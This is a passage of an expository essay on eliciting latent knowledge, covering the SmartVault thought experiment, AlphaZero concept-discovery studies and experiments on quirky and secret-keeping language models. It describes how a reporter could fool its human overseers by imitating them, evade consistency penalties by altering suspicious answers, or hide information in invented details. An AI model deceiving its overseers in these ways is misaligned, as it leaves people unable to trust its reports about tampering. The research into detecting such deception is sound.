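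H might also be smaller than Christiano and colleagues assume. A predictor trained on human writing, or on videos of people, probably has to represent what people believe in order to predict what they do. A human simulator could then look up the viewer's beliefs in the predictor's activity, just as the direct translator looks up the diamond, without needing its own model of human reasoning. A complexity penalty might then hardly distinguish between the two, even if every concept were a single direction.

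Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing computing time. The human simulator has to reason its way to a person's conclusion, while the direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has, say, 10¹³ variables, finding the relevant ones could take longer than imitating a person, whose reasoning about easy scenes may not take much computation. They were more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample, because a carefully chosen training set might include problems hard enough that imitation would take a lot of computation.

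Christiano and colleagues also considered penalizing reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator works with only one, because it depends on exactly how that predictor represents things. The human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it would work with any predictor that represents them in the same way. But it can evade the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they don't match those of the predictor it was trained with. These checks are simple if the predictor is easy to describe. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a simulation of low-level physics, which applies a few short laws to an enormous number of variables, could defeat all of these penalties. With such a predictor, T would be extremely long for questions about people, because defining "person" in terms of atoms would take an extremely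 long description, but not for questions about diamonds.

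## Whether small steps connect human concepts to the model's

A translation that is too long to write down might still be easy to learn a little at a time. Nersessian could trace the reasoned steps from Faraday's idea of the electromagnetic field to Einstein's, much as Fleck would have expected. Physicists could take those steps because some of them had mastered both the old theory and the new one, argued in print about where the old one failed, and wrote textbooks for the next generation. A trained network comes with no textbook and no colleagues who know both its concepts and ours. But it does pass through many intermediate states during training, and gradient descent changes it only slightly at each step.

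### When training learns faster than people can explain

Christiano and colleagues came to this question while trying to give the reporter better training data. The human simulator does well because the people who label scenes know only what the video and the actions reveal. Suppose instead that a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the scene. If the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses a person could think of and the operator exploits number 9, an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will notice nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer. Unfortunately, a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, gives the right answer whenever the predictor has detected the trick. That reporter still fails if the vault's AI uses a fact about transistors that no person knows.

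The natural response is to teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for every way people knowingly improve their picture of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. They imagine AI assistants that speed this up, and they assume the assistants are honest. If people could learn each new concept soon after the predictor did, their ontology would stay close to the predictor's.

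Their counterexample is that science may take more effort than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent keeps any change that improves predictions, whereas scientists adopt only changes they understand, and there is no particular reason why both should need the same effort. In the protein-folding example mentioned earlier, they imagine a future in which the best way to learn about biology is to train ever larger networks like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and people know only that these networks predict well.

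The amount of computation matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to what training the predictor requires, since developers would otherwise be tempted to skip it. Suppose the predictor takes 100 units of computation to train, and assistants able to explain everything in it would take 1,000. A developer who has only 110 units can train assistants that explain only part of it. A reporter that imitates the people they help will pass every test those people can devise, but fail when the vault exploits something they don't yet understand.

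This is an argument from plausibility, and Christiano and colleagues accept that someone might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. The argument also concerns resources, because even if every small step exists and can be taught, teaching them all could take more resources than are available.

### Adopting the better model outright

If science is too slow, people could simply take over what gradient descent finds. *Imitative generalization* is a speculative proposal for doing this. It has roughly three parts:

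1. Consider the possible changes to a person's picture of the world.
2. Train a model to forecast what a person, with AI help, would predict after making a given change.
3. Search for the change that leads to the best predictions, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable.

The change selected by the search might be a few pages on how transistors malfunction when they get hot, because someone who believed those pages would predict camera failures better. The person's existing knowledge about diamonds and robbers would stay the same, and "the diamond is gone" would keep its meaning. The person could then operate the vault and label scenes with this better understanding.

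But the search mainly rewards prediction, and the picture that predicts best might contain no diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict the video very well and have no idea how to answer a question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues add that the new picture might keep the old words but change their meanings, which is just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. The penalty on improbable changes offers some protection, since most people would find it improbable that there are no diamonds, but a large enough gain in prediction would outweigh the penalty.

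Students of Newtonian mechanics avoid this problem because they keep their ordinary words while they learn "force" and "mass". Imitative generalization doesn't require anyone to keep the ordinary words.

Christiano and colleagues think people could still come to understand a model they could never have discovered, because they can examine it. As a comparison, they imagine that the aliens who simulate our universe give us the program, a computer powerful enough to run it, and software that turns its output into video. Working out the program's rules by experiment might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program, people could watch its variables change while watching themselves walk around on the screen. Once somebody guessed which variables correspond to which familiar things, the answer might be obvious, and the whole job might take only a few years.

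Researchers can pause a model, change one quantity and run it again, which Kepler couldn't do with the orbit of Mars. But Christiano and colleagues want more than the claim that people would recognize the right answer. They want to describe how people would recognize it, for any model the researchers might receive. They are right to insist on this, since the flexible search that Sutter and colleagues tested found a nearly perfect correspondence in networks with random weights, which shows that a correspondence can seem to fit and still be an invention of the person looking for it.

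### Following a chess program as it learned

AlphaZero is a good case for testing how far people can follow a machine's learning. It learned without human games, and engineers routinely save copies of a network during training, called *checkpoints*, so researchers can study how AlphaZero learned from start to finish.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained AlphaZero for a million steps and searched its checkpoints for human concepts. They wrote definitions of 116 concepts, such as having both bishops, and added the components that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, uses to evaluate a position. For each concept, they fitted linear probes to the network's activity on positions from human games, at every layer and at many points in training.

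Most concepts were hard to read from the network's activity until about 32,000 training steps, and then quickly became readable. The value of the pieces became readable first. The researchers also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from six broad concepts. Material (how many pieces each side has, and which) and space began to contribute to the prediction after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to contribute after 8,000, but became important only from about 32,000. The worth of each piece, measured in pawns, settled near the usual textbook values after 128,000.

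Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the researchers, reviewed games between checkpoints without having seen these results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude idea of what pieces are worth, while the version at 32,000 had a solid one. The later version won all 100 games between them. He thought the version at 64,000 understood king safety better, and it won 79 of 100 games against the 32,000 version and drew 20. His account agrees with the probes, and human beginners also learn the value of the pieces first.

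People have more trouble following the later stages. Most concepts stopped getting easier to read about halfway through the network's layers, so the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something outside the researchers' list. When the researchers split the network's activity into patterns without using human concepts, they couldn't explain most of those in the later layers. As the program grew stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read and then harder again. Its measure of material became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps.

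This looks like a mild case of what Christiano and colleagues feared, in which a better model drops a familiar concept. It is mild because a linear probe can miss a concept that the network has started to store in another way, and AlphaZero obviously still treated queens as valuable.

AlphaZero's first moves also became less varied with training, while those of human players became more varied over time. White has 20 possible first moves, and the untrained network gave them all about the same probability. By the end of training, its choices were about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. In human games recorded before 1800, White almost always moved the king's pawn forward two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, human choices were about as varied as an even choice among three or four moves. McGrath and colleagues don't know why the trends differ, but they point out that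 the historical records mostly cover strong players, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

AlphaZero's preferences also varied between training runs. Many experts consider two replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply probabilities of 86 and 89 percent, while the other two gave the rival reply 89 and 93 percent. Somebody who had learned one run's preference here would have been badly wrong about two of the others. The values of the pieces, however, were similar in the three runs that the researchers compared.

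### Teaching grandmasters something new

Unlike McGrath and colleagues, who looked for concepts that people already had, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ones that people lacked and taught them to the four grandmasters mentioned earlier (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

To choose a move, AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the line of play that the search preferred and some lines that it had rejected, and recorded the network's activity at each position along each line. They then looked for a list of weights, v, such that at every step

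v · z(preferred) > v · z(rejected)

Here z is the activity, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Many lists of weights would do, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which sets most weights to zero. Whatever v measures is higher throughout the preferred line, so it may be part of the reason for the preference. (Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the researchers reversed the inequality.)

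This procedure needs no human labels. A forum post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, connects it to ELK for this reason, and cites Collin Burns's argument that such methods should still work on systems more capable than people. But the search partly replaces labels by marking some lines of play as better than others. The SmartVault has no comparable signal that marks a scene as tampered with.

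Most candidates from this procedure are useless. Some are ideas that every player knows, and others apply to a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The first test was *teachability*. The student was an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint, the latest one that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the students that learned a concept reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

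The second filter was *novelty*. Schut and colleagues had started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it learned late. They tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from the activity that AlphaZero's own games produce, and separately from the activity that grandmasters' games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

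In the test, the grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each concept, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
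|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but the gain calculated from the counts is 9.) Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The published standard error for that average, 0.12, seems too small, because eight gains and two losses imply at least 0.3. With a standard error of 0.3, the average gain is still larger than chance would usually produce, but not by a wide margin.

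The cause of the gain is also unclear. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the training phase may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, although they think players at this level do that anyway. The grandmasters had no comparison group like the one for the network students, which trained on random positions. A fifth player who had studied random AlphaZero moves would have helped show what caused the gain.

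One puzzle illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push exposed Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a lasting advantage. The sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had stayed at home. Players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new, as was a queen sacrifice whose benefits emerged slowly. The player's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

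The gap in this case was therefore small, and most of its parts were familiar. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The player had begun to apply a concept that nobody could state, much as physics students learn to apply "force" from worked examples. Applying a concept this way is enough to win games, but it would not satisfy the owner of the SmartVault, who wants an answer to a question.

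Results from four players can show only that such learning is possible. Chess also avoids the problem that made imitative generalization fail. The rules define what a queen is and who has won, however AlphaZero represents them internally, so a student's words for pieces and outcomes always apply to the game it plays. No such rules fix a shared vocabulary for a model of an economy or a cell.

### A sign that a concept is missing

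People can take the next step only if they know where their own concepts fall short. Kuhn knew that he had misread Aristotle because his reading made some sentences absurd. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical counterpart to this sign.

Parisini and colleagues imagine a traveller who believes that the earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, one distance shrinks as the other grows, but if the traveller dives into the sea, both shrink. The traveller has no concept of depth to explain this. They call depth a *frustrating* concept, a term from the physics of magnets, because it makes two quantities that should oppose each other move together.

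To detect one in a network, they take two known concepts and a third pattern that a sparse autoencoder has found without labels. Let Z be the similarity between the two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the third pattern, all on a scale from −1 to 1. The three are frustrated if

sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

In the traveller's case Z is negative, because the two distances oppose each other. S₁ and S₂ are also negative, because each distance shrinks with depth, so their product is positive and its sign differs from Z's. Parisini and colleagues measure similarity by giving most weight to differences that would change the network's answer to the task. When they used ordinary geometric similarity instead, they couldn't tell a round earth from a flat one.

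One experiment used 600 artificial data sets with a controlled relationship between a hidden concept and the known ones. Classifiers that had to reason through the known concepts did worse when the hidden concept was frustrating than when it reinforced the known ones. Classifiers without that restriction did about equally well in both cases, so the loss came from the restricted vocabulary rather than from a harder task.

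They also tried real data. In 28,000 news headlines labelled as sarcastic or not, positive and negative sentiment oppose each other, but both rise with the intensity of the sentiment. A classifier given only those two concepts showed more frustration than one also given intensity. The same happened with photographs of gulls and terns when the researchers left out whether the wings had a solid pattern. But the evidence is thin. Both comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0488, the weakest result from ten pairs that still passes the usual threshold of 0.05, and the ten pairs in each comparison came from overlapping portions of the same data.

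A frustrated trio also isn't a contradiction in itself. The hours a person spends each day asleep, at work and on everything else must add up to 24, so each tends to fall when another rises. All three relations are negative, which counts as frustration, but no concept is missing. In the two real tests, the researchers already had the third concept and had withheld it. In a model with unfamiliar concepts, they could use a high score to decide where to look, but they would have to work out what they had found. That would still be useful when there are millions of places to look.

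### Learners from before the revolution

In the AlphaZero case, people learned from a machine. Researchers could also test the reverse by training a language model only on text from before a scientific revolution and then teaching it what came after. Unlike historians studying the physicists of 1900, they could measure how many examples the learner needed, whether the order of the lessons mattered, and what changed in its internal activity when it succeeded.

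Suitable models now exist. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with its own cutoff, lists several others, including GPT-1900 and Talkie-1930. GPT-1900's training data predates relativity, while Talkie-1930's should cover both relativity and quantum mechanics. Asking a modern model to imitate a historical person is no substitute. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found the results unconvincing, while a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 was free of later ideas but less fluent and cogent than the real sources.

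The published results so far mostly measure how well these models predict later text, and a proper test on later science still seems to be missing. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives the number of bits each model needs to encode a byte of text (roughly one character), with fewer bits meaning better prediction. For the main model, which has a cutoff of 1913, this number rises by 30 percent on text from after the cutoff. It rises by 41 percent for Talkie-1930 and 40 percent for GPT-1900, but also by 42 percent for Llama 3.1, a modern model with a cutoff of 2023. Science can hardly have changed as much since 2023 as it did after 1900, so most of the rise probably comes from names, events and style. *Lüshi-1840* warns that such a rise means little without a control model for comparison, because some texts are harder for any model to predict.

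These models are also weak. Talkie-1930 scored between 20 and 23 on the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. If a model like Talkie failed to learn quantum mechanics, the reason might be a conceptual gap, or just that the model isn't very good at learning physics.

### Whether gradual change can be followed

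History suggests that people can retrace a large conceptual change if, at every stage, someone thought in the intermediate concepts and left a record. Saved checkpoints meet the first half of this condition better than history does, because each is a working copy of an intermediate stage. Researchers can play against it, probe it, or, as Schut and colleagues did, use it as a student. Sudden changes are also less of an obstacle. AlphaZero adopted the king's pawn opening within about 10,000 steps, or one percent of its training, but engineers could save a copy every hundred steps during that period.

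Checkpoints are a weaker record of conceptual change than the writings of Faraday and Maxwell, who gave their reasons for changing their minds. A checkpoint holds the result of a change but contains no explanation of why it was an improvement, so Kramnik had to work that out by studying the games. He could do so for the early stages because he already knew what the program was learning.

People also have little time to study a model before a new one replaces it. *Science* published a description of AlphaZero in 2018. The study of its checkpoints appeared in 2022, and the study that taught 13 of its concepts to four people appeared in 2025. Companies now replace their leading language models within months. Some of what people learn from one model will carry over to the next. The values of the chess pieces carried over between AlphaZero's training runs, but the choice between two good replies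 to the Ruy Lopez did not. AI assistants could do much of the studying, but then the computation they use has to be counted, as in the counterexample about science and gradient descent.

A plan that takes less work is to start with a checkpoint that people fully understand, build a reporter for it, and adjust the reporter slightly for each later checkpoint. But small errors can add up over many adjustments. Suppose there are 1,000 checkpoints, and each version of the reporter disagrees with the one before on a random one in a thousand yes-or-no questions. If nobody corrects the errors, the last version will disagree with the first on about 43 percent of questions, close to the 50 percent expected if it answered by tossing a coin.

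People can correct the drift wherever they know the right answer, but not where it involves tampering that nobody knows how to recognize. The later checkpoints are the most likely to have learned about such tampering.

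## How much translation is needed, and how to check it

The owner of the SmartVault needs to know whether the diamond is on its pedestal, not everything the predictor knows. A reporter that could answer this and similar plain questions would remove most of the danger. Christiano and colleagues call this limited aim *narrow elicitation*. It covers questions that people already understand, in situations where the answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening. It doesn't require an AI to teach anyone a new concept or to settle borderline cases. If something happened that nobody had the words to ask about, Christiano and colleagues would accept an AI that attributed it to chance.

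Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers couldn't share laws about "planets", but both could ask where Mars would be next month. If people mainly need answers to questions like that, being unable to translate a model's theory might do little harm.

### Questions that survive a change of theory

Suppose an AI describes the world as fundamental fields that change from one instant to the next, with no lasting objects. Someone asks it, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" Christiano and colleagues think it should answer "yes", even though the question seems to have no answer in the AI's terms. People use "the same chair" to explain that the chair looks as it did a minute ago because nothing happened to it. If someone had swapped it for a copy, the two would look alike because someone chose the copy to match. These two histories also differ in the fields, so an AI that can tell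 them apart has what it needs to answer, even if it has no concept of a chair.

If someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, philosophers could argue about whether it was still the same chair. Christiano and colleagues don't ask the AI to settle that question. They would count its answer as a failure only if it said that nothing had happened to the chair.

Their other example is a concept that is mistaken as well as coarse. Doctors once blamed epidemics on *miasma*, or bad air. Suppose an AI models flu as caused by viruses, while its owners believe in miasma. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the owners ask whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would prefer the AI to answer "yes", even though miasma doesn't exist, because something real at the party produced the pattern of illness that the owners use the word to explain. If a poisoner had instead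 found the guest list and poisoned all ten guests, the answer should be "no", although the owners might well have guessed miasma.

Kitcher read Priestley in a similar way, taking "dephlogisticated air" to refer to oxygen when Priestley had a jar of it in front of him. The method has a drawback in both cases. An owner who hears "yes, there was miasma" learns that the illness had a common source, but may open the windows and not wash their hands. The answer keeps the word connected to what people have observed, but also keeps the false expectations that come with it. Christiano and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy. They wouldn't use miasma as a decisive test of a method, because the believers' idea of it isn't detailed enough to settle the right answer.

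In both the chair and the miasma examples, the owners want to know why things look the way they do, and they have an ordinary explanation in mind. For a video of people going about their lives, the ordinary explanation is that the people are there and well and the camera works. The alternatives are that the camera points at a screen, that the people are actors, or that somebody has replaced them with lifelike machines. Each of these would look normal only if someone had worked to make it so. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the alternatives, but doesn't have to explain how the deception works. So translating one distinction can be enough even when translating the whole theory is impossible.

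### Where narrow questions stop

Suppose an AI assembles a strawberry from separate atoms. Whether it is really a strawberry depends on which arrangements of atoms count as one, and people have never had to decide that. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking where it came from instead. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled strawberry has no such history, and the best account of its origin in human terms may be that something happened for which people have no concept. That is enough for an AI's owner who wants ordinary fruit, but not for one who wants to know whether the assembled fruit is safe to eat.

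Christiano and colleagues also imagine that tiny machines have got into the brain of a man named Bob. When Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, the machines make him pick 7. People can explain such choices only as random, so the researchers would accept "chance" as the explanation. Then Alice asks him for the capital of France and he replies "Paris". People would normally explain this by saying that Bob learned the fact and is answering honestly. If a machine has taken over that part of his brain and produced the reply, it would be plainly wrong to say that he learned it at school.

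So narrow questions can reveal the machines only where the machines replace something people have a picture of. Machines that swayed thousands of Bob's arbitrary choices could change the course of his life without making any narrow answer false. Christiano and colleagues recognize this worry and treat it separately, as subtle manipulation.

They still think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. People could use them to stay alive and well while they learn more, and leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves. In their sketch, a person uses narrow answers about the next day or so to choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually a slightly later version of themselves. That person chooses the next, and so on, until the chain reaches someone who can judge things that nobody today could, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally. The chain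 is vulnerable to gradual corruption, because each person in it could pass every check and the last could still hold values that the first would have rejected.

Earlier work on ontology identification had a broader aim. De Blanc wanted an agent to carry its whole goal into a new model of the world, and Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer has to decide what counts as diamond in every state it can bring about. Such an agent would search for strange states, so the borderline cases matter most. The SmartVault's owner is asking about only one diamond, which nobody should have touched. Arguments that no translation could cover every possible state are therefore much stronger against the diamond maximizer than against the reporter.

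### Why a good fit is weaker evidence for a reporter

Even the answer to a narrow question has to be checked, and historians have an advantage in checking theirs. Aristotle's text was complete long before Kuhn read it, and nobody revised it to suit his interpretation. So when Kuhn's new reading of "motion" made sense of passages that had puzzled him, that was evidence for the reading.

An even clearer case is Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece. In 1952 the architect Michael Ventris proposed that its language was Greek and assigned sounds to its signs. The archaeologist Carl Blegen then tried these sounds on a tablet from Pylos that Ventris had not used in the decipherment. The signs spelled a word for "tripod" beside drawings of tripods, and words for "three-handled" and "four-handled" beside drawings of vessels with those numbers of handles. A wrong decipherment would have been very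 unlikely to produce these matches.

Engineers, by contrast, train a reporter to match people's judgments, so the match gives no reason to prefer the direct translator to the human simulator. The predictor can't object to a bad translation the way a French speaker can, because its numbers stay the same however a reporter interprets them. The closest equivalent to the Pylos tablet would be a kind of scene that was left out of training and about which people find out independently what is true.

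Christiano and colleagues hope that if people could study the predictor's variables directly, the right match with familiar things would still "click into place". This is plausible because variables that really stand for the diamond should be connected in the right ways with the variables for the pedestal, the thief's bag and the light reflected into the camera. A wrong match might explain a few of these connections, but the right one should explain hundreds that nobody had considered when proposing it.

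But people have felt this sure and been mistaken. In the 1650s the scholar Athanasius Kircher published long, confident translations of Egyptian hieroglyphs that were almost entirely wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore don't rely on the feeling. They want to write down what people check when a match seems right, so that engineers could train a reporter to pass that check.

### Consistency checks

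One possible check is consistency. No single answer from a human simulator looks wrong, but the simulator works out each scene separately, so its answers about different scenes may not fit together.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) sorts most of the contest's 197 proposals into families and describes how each could fail. One such check came from a prizewinner who imagined a robber putting a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, and nobody watching could notice. The human simulator answers "stolen" nine times and then "safe", although the ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical. A direct translator would answer "stolen" every time. Engineers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers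 jump when the predictor's activity has barely changed.

This check fails if small changes in the predictor's activity can represent large changes in the world. A predictor might store its picture of the vault as something like a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but barely changes the activity. The direct translator's answers would then change sharply too.

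A subtler check looks for odd correlations. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Some action, X, helps to corrupt the camera's picture. For example, X might be reading the same place in a computer's memory over and over, which can damage the data stored next to it. The predictor's calculations reflect this effect, but people don't know about it. When X happens, the vault has a 49 percent chance of tampering with the camera and a 1 percent chance of stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People would have expected it to look safe only about 2 percent of the time, and would consider tampering and a successful defence equally good explanations.

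| Given X, how often the reporter's answers imply that | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| the vault tampered with the camera | 49% | 25% |
| the vault stopped the robber | 1% | 25% |
| both happened | 0.5% | less than 1% |
| both would have happened if unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator starts from the predicted video. Whenever the diamond looks safe, it gives half the credit to tampering and half to successful defence, and it hardly ever reports both because either one is enough to explain the video. Its answers therefore make the two look negatively correlated, though nothing in the vault would explain the correlation. Engineers could detect this pattern across many scenes and penalize it.

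A bad reporter could learn to avoid the penalty by starting with the human simulator's answers, searching for pairs of events that would look suspicious, and altering some answers until the suspicious pattern disappeared. To do this, it needs some idea of where people's expectations go wrong, and a model only slightly better than a person's might provide that with far less computation than the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because if consistency were enough to determine the truth, people wouldn't also need to prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. They add that their argument is far from conclusive, and that some check might still give honest answers a real advantage.

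Many contestants instead tried to make honesty useful by proposing to reward a reporter whenever its answers helped a second AI do some task, such as guessing the predictor's activity. But there are always questions to which people don't know the answer, and a reporter could answer these in whatever way encodes the most information for the second AI. As an extreme example, the Alignment Research Center mentions invented details about the dark side of the moon, which would contradict nothing else the reporter says.

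In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. A direct translator might meet this expectation because the predictor has one unit for each fact and a strong connection between the two units. A human simulator meets it because it searches for a story that people will find consistent. If engineers could trace the reason, they could prefer the reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor. But nobody had defined "reason" in a way that a training procedure could use, and Christiano and colleagues called the idea vague.

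### Tests on models that answer falsely

Experiments can show whether reporters go wrong in the predicted way in ordinary networks, though they can't test the worst case. In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues took eight language models, none larger than about 12 billion adjustable numbers. They gave a separate copy of each model extra training on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, making 96 models. The training rewarded correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and a particular mistake when "Bob" appeared. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

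They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's. With Alice's name, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The same ambiguity arises in training the SmartVault's reporter. With Bob's name, the answer the model is about to give can differ from the correct one.

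The score was the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on Bob's answers averaged 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers with Alice averaged 0.87. The best method recovered 75 percent of the gap between these averages, for a score of about 0.79. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89 percent. Mallen and colleagues got the most reliable results from the middle layers, where the activity seems to reflect the correct answer no matter whom the prompt names.

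This is encouraging because the probes mostly learned the truth when they could have learned the model's output instead. But the average combines very different results. The best method recovered 86 percent of the gap for judging whether one sentence implies another, but only 40 percent for science questions.

One of the other methods, *Contrast Consistent Search*, is a consistency check. It looks for a direction in the activity along which a statement and its denial get probabilities that add up to one, and it uses labels only to decide which end of that direction means "true". It recovered 54 percent of the gap when researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but 15 percent when they fitted it to all the questions, with both names. A likely reason is that Bob's false answers are consistent too, since he also rejects the denial of whatever he accepts.

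Mallen and colleagues also tried to flag untrustworthy answers without working out the right ones. They recorded the probes' usual scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new case departed from them. The method separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. An owner who can refuse a suspicious plan may need no more translation than such a warning. In a real system, though, unfamiliar but honest cases would also look unusual, so the owner would have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

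Later researchers have tested models that keep secrets. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word without stating it. They could recover the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activity. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three families of secret-keeping models, and both kinds of method helped an auditor uncover the secrets. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers train an extra persona inside the model to reveal what the model has left out, so no outside decoder has to interpret its activity.

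These tests concern concealment more than translation, because people and the model already share the concepts involved, such as a secret word, a correct sum or the capital of France. Mallen and colleagues explain that researchers choose such questions because nobody could mark the reporter's answers if even experts didn't know the right ones. *MechELK* (2026) has the same limit by definition, since its main score is the share of answers that match a known truth. One of its question sets is TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to elicit common human errors from models. A method could score perfectly on all these tests and still fail on a model that sorts the world into unfamiliar kinds.

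Even without unfamiliar kinds, success isn't assured. Christiano and colleagues advise anyone limited to existing methods to train many different reporters and to reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies on data sets built to reproduce three difficulties that they expect in practice. One remedy combines several predictors in an ensemble, and the other combines label-free methods with training on easy questions. The remedies sometimes beat the older techniques, but no technique did reliably well on all three difficulties.

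Tests in simulated worlds could come closer to a real mismatch. Researchers could train a predictor on video from a simulated vault, without any human text, and train its reporter only on labels that a viewer could supply. The simulator would record where the diamond really was, so the researchers could check the reporter's answers on scenes that fooled every viewer. The orbit networks that learned either Kepler's or Newton's variables suggest that such predictors needn't store the quantities people would look for, even when they predict very well.

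### Descriptions that come from the describer

Another difficulty with a reporter that writes sentences is that the sentences may be true without coming from the model it describes. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that feed one model's activity into a second model, the verbalizer, and ask the verbalizer questions. For instance, the first model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer is asked to name the country's currency. One method, LIT, trains the verbalizer for this task, and the other, Patchscopes, uses it without that training.

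For comparison, an ordinary copy of the verbalizer received the original text but no activity. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question, such as which sport an athlete plays or which country a dish comes from.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Reading the activity gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from the activity and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama, which named the right currency 82 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for LIT. The activity therefore holds enough of the text for a verbalizer to recover the question and answer it from its own knowledge.

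In a further test, Li and colleagues deliberately gave the verbalizer knowledge that the other model lacked. The verbalizer tended to make up answers from its own knowledge and present them as a description of the other model, which is close to how a human simulator works. The test is useful because it separates two sources of an answer that normally agree.

They also used Ministral, a model from a different family, as the verbalizer. When it read Llama's activity through LIT, accuracy on currencies fell from 79 percent to zero, and it stayed at or below 20 percent on every kind of question. That may only mean that the training was poor. Still, the two models had learned from similar text and could both answer such questions, so knowing the same facts was not enough for one to read the other.

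Bazzani and Mossing's descriptions did better than the text alone when Qwen guessed an author's age or first language, so activity can sometimes supply information that a model wouldn't report from reading. The methods and questions both differ between the studies. A model may have judged an author's age without stating it, whereas any verbalizer can already name the currency of the United States.

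### Extending the answers beyond the easy cases

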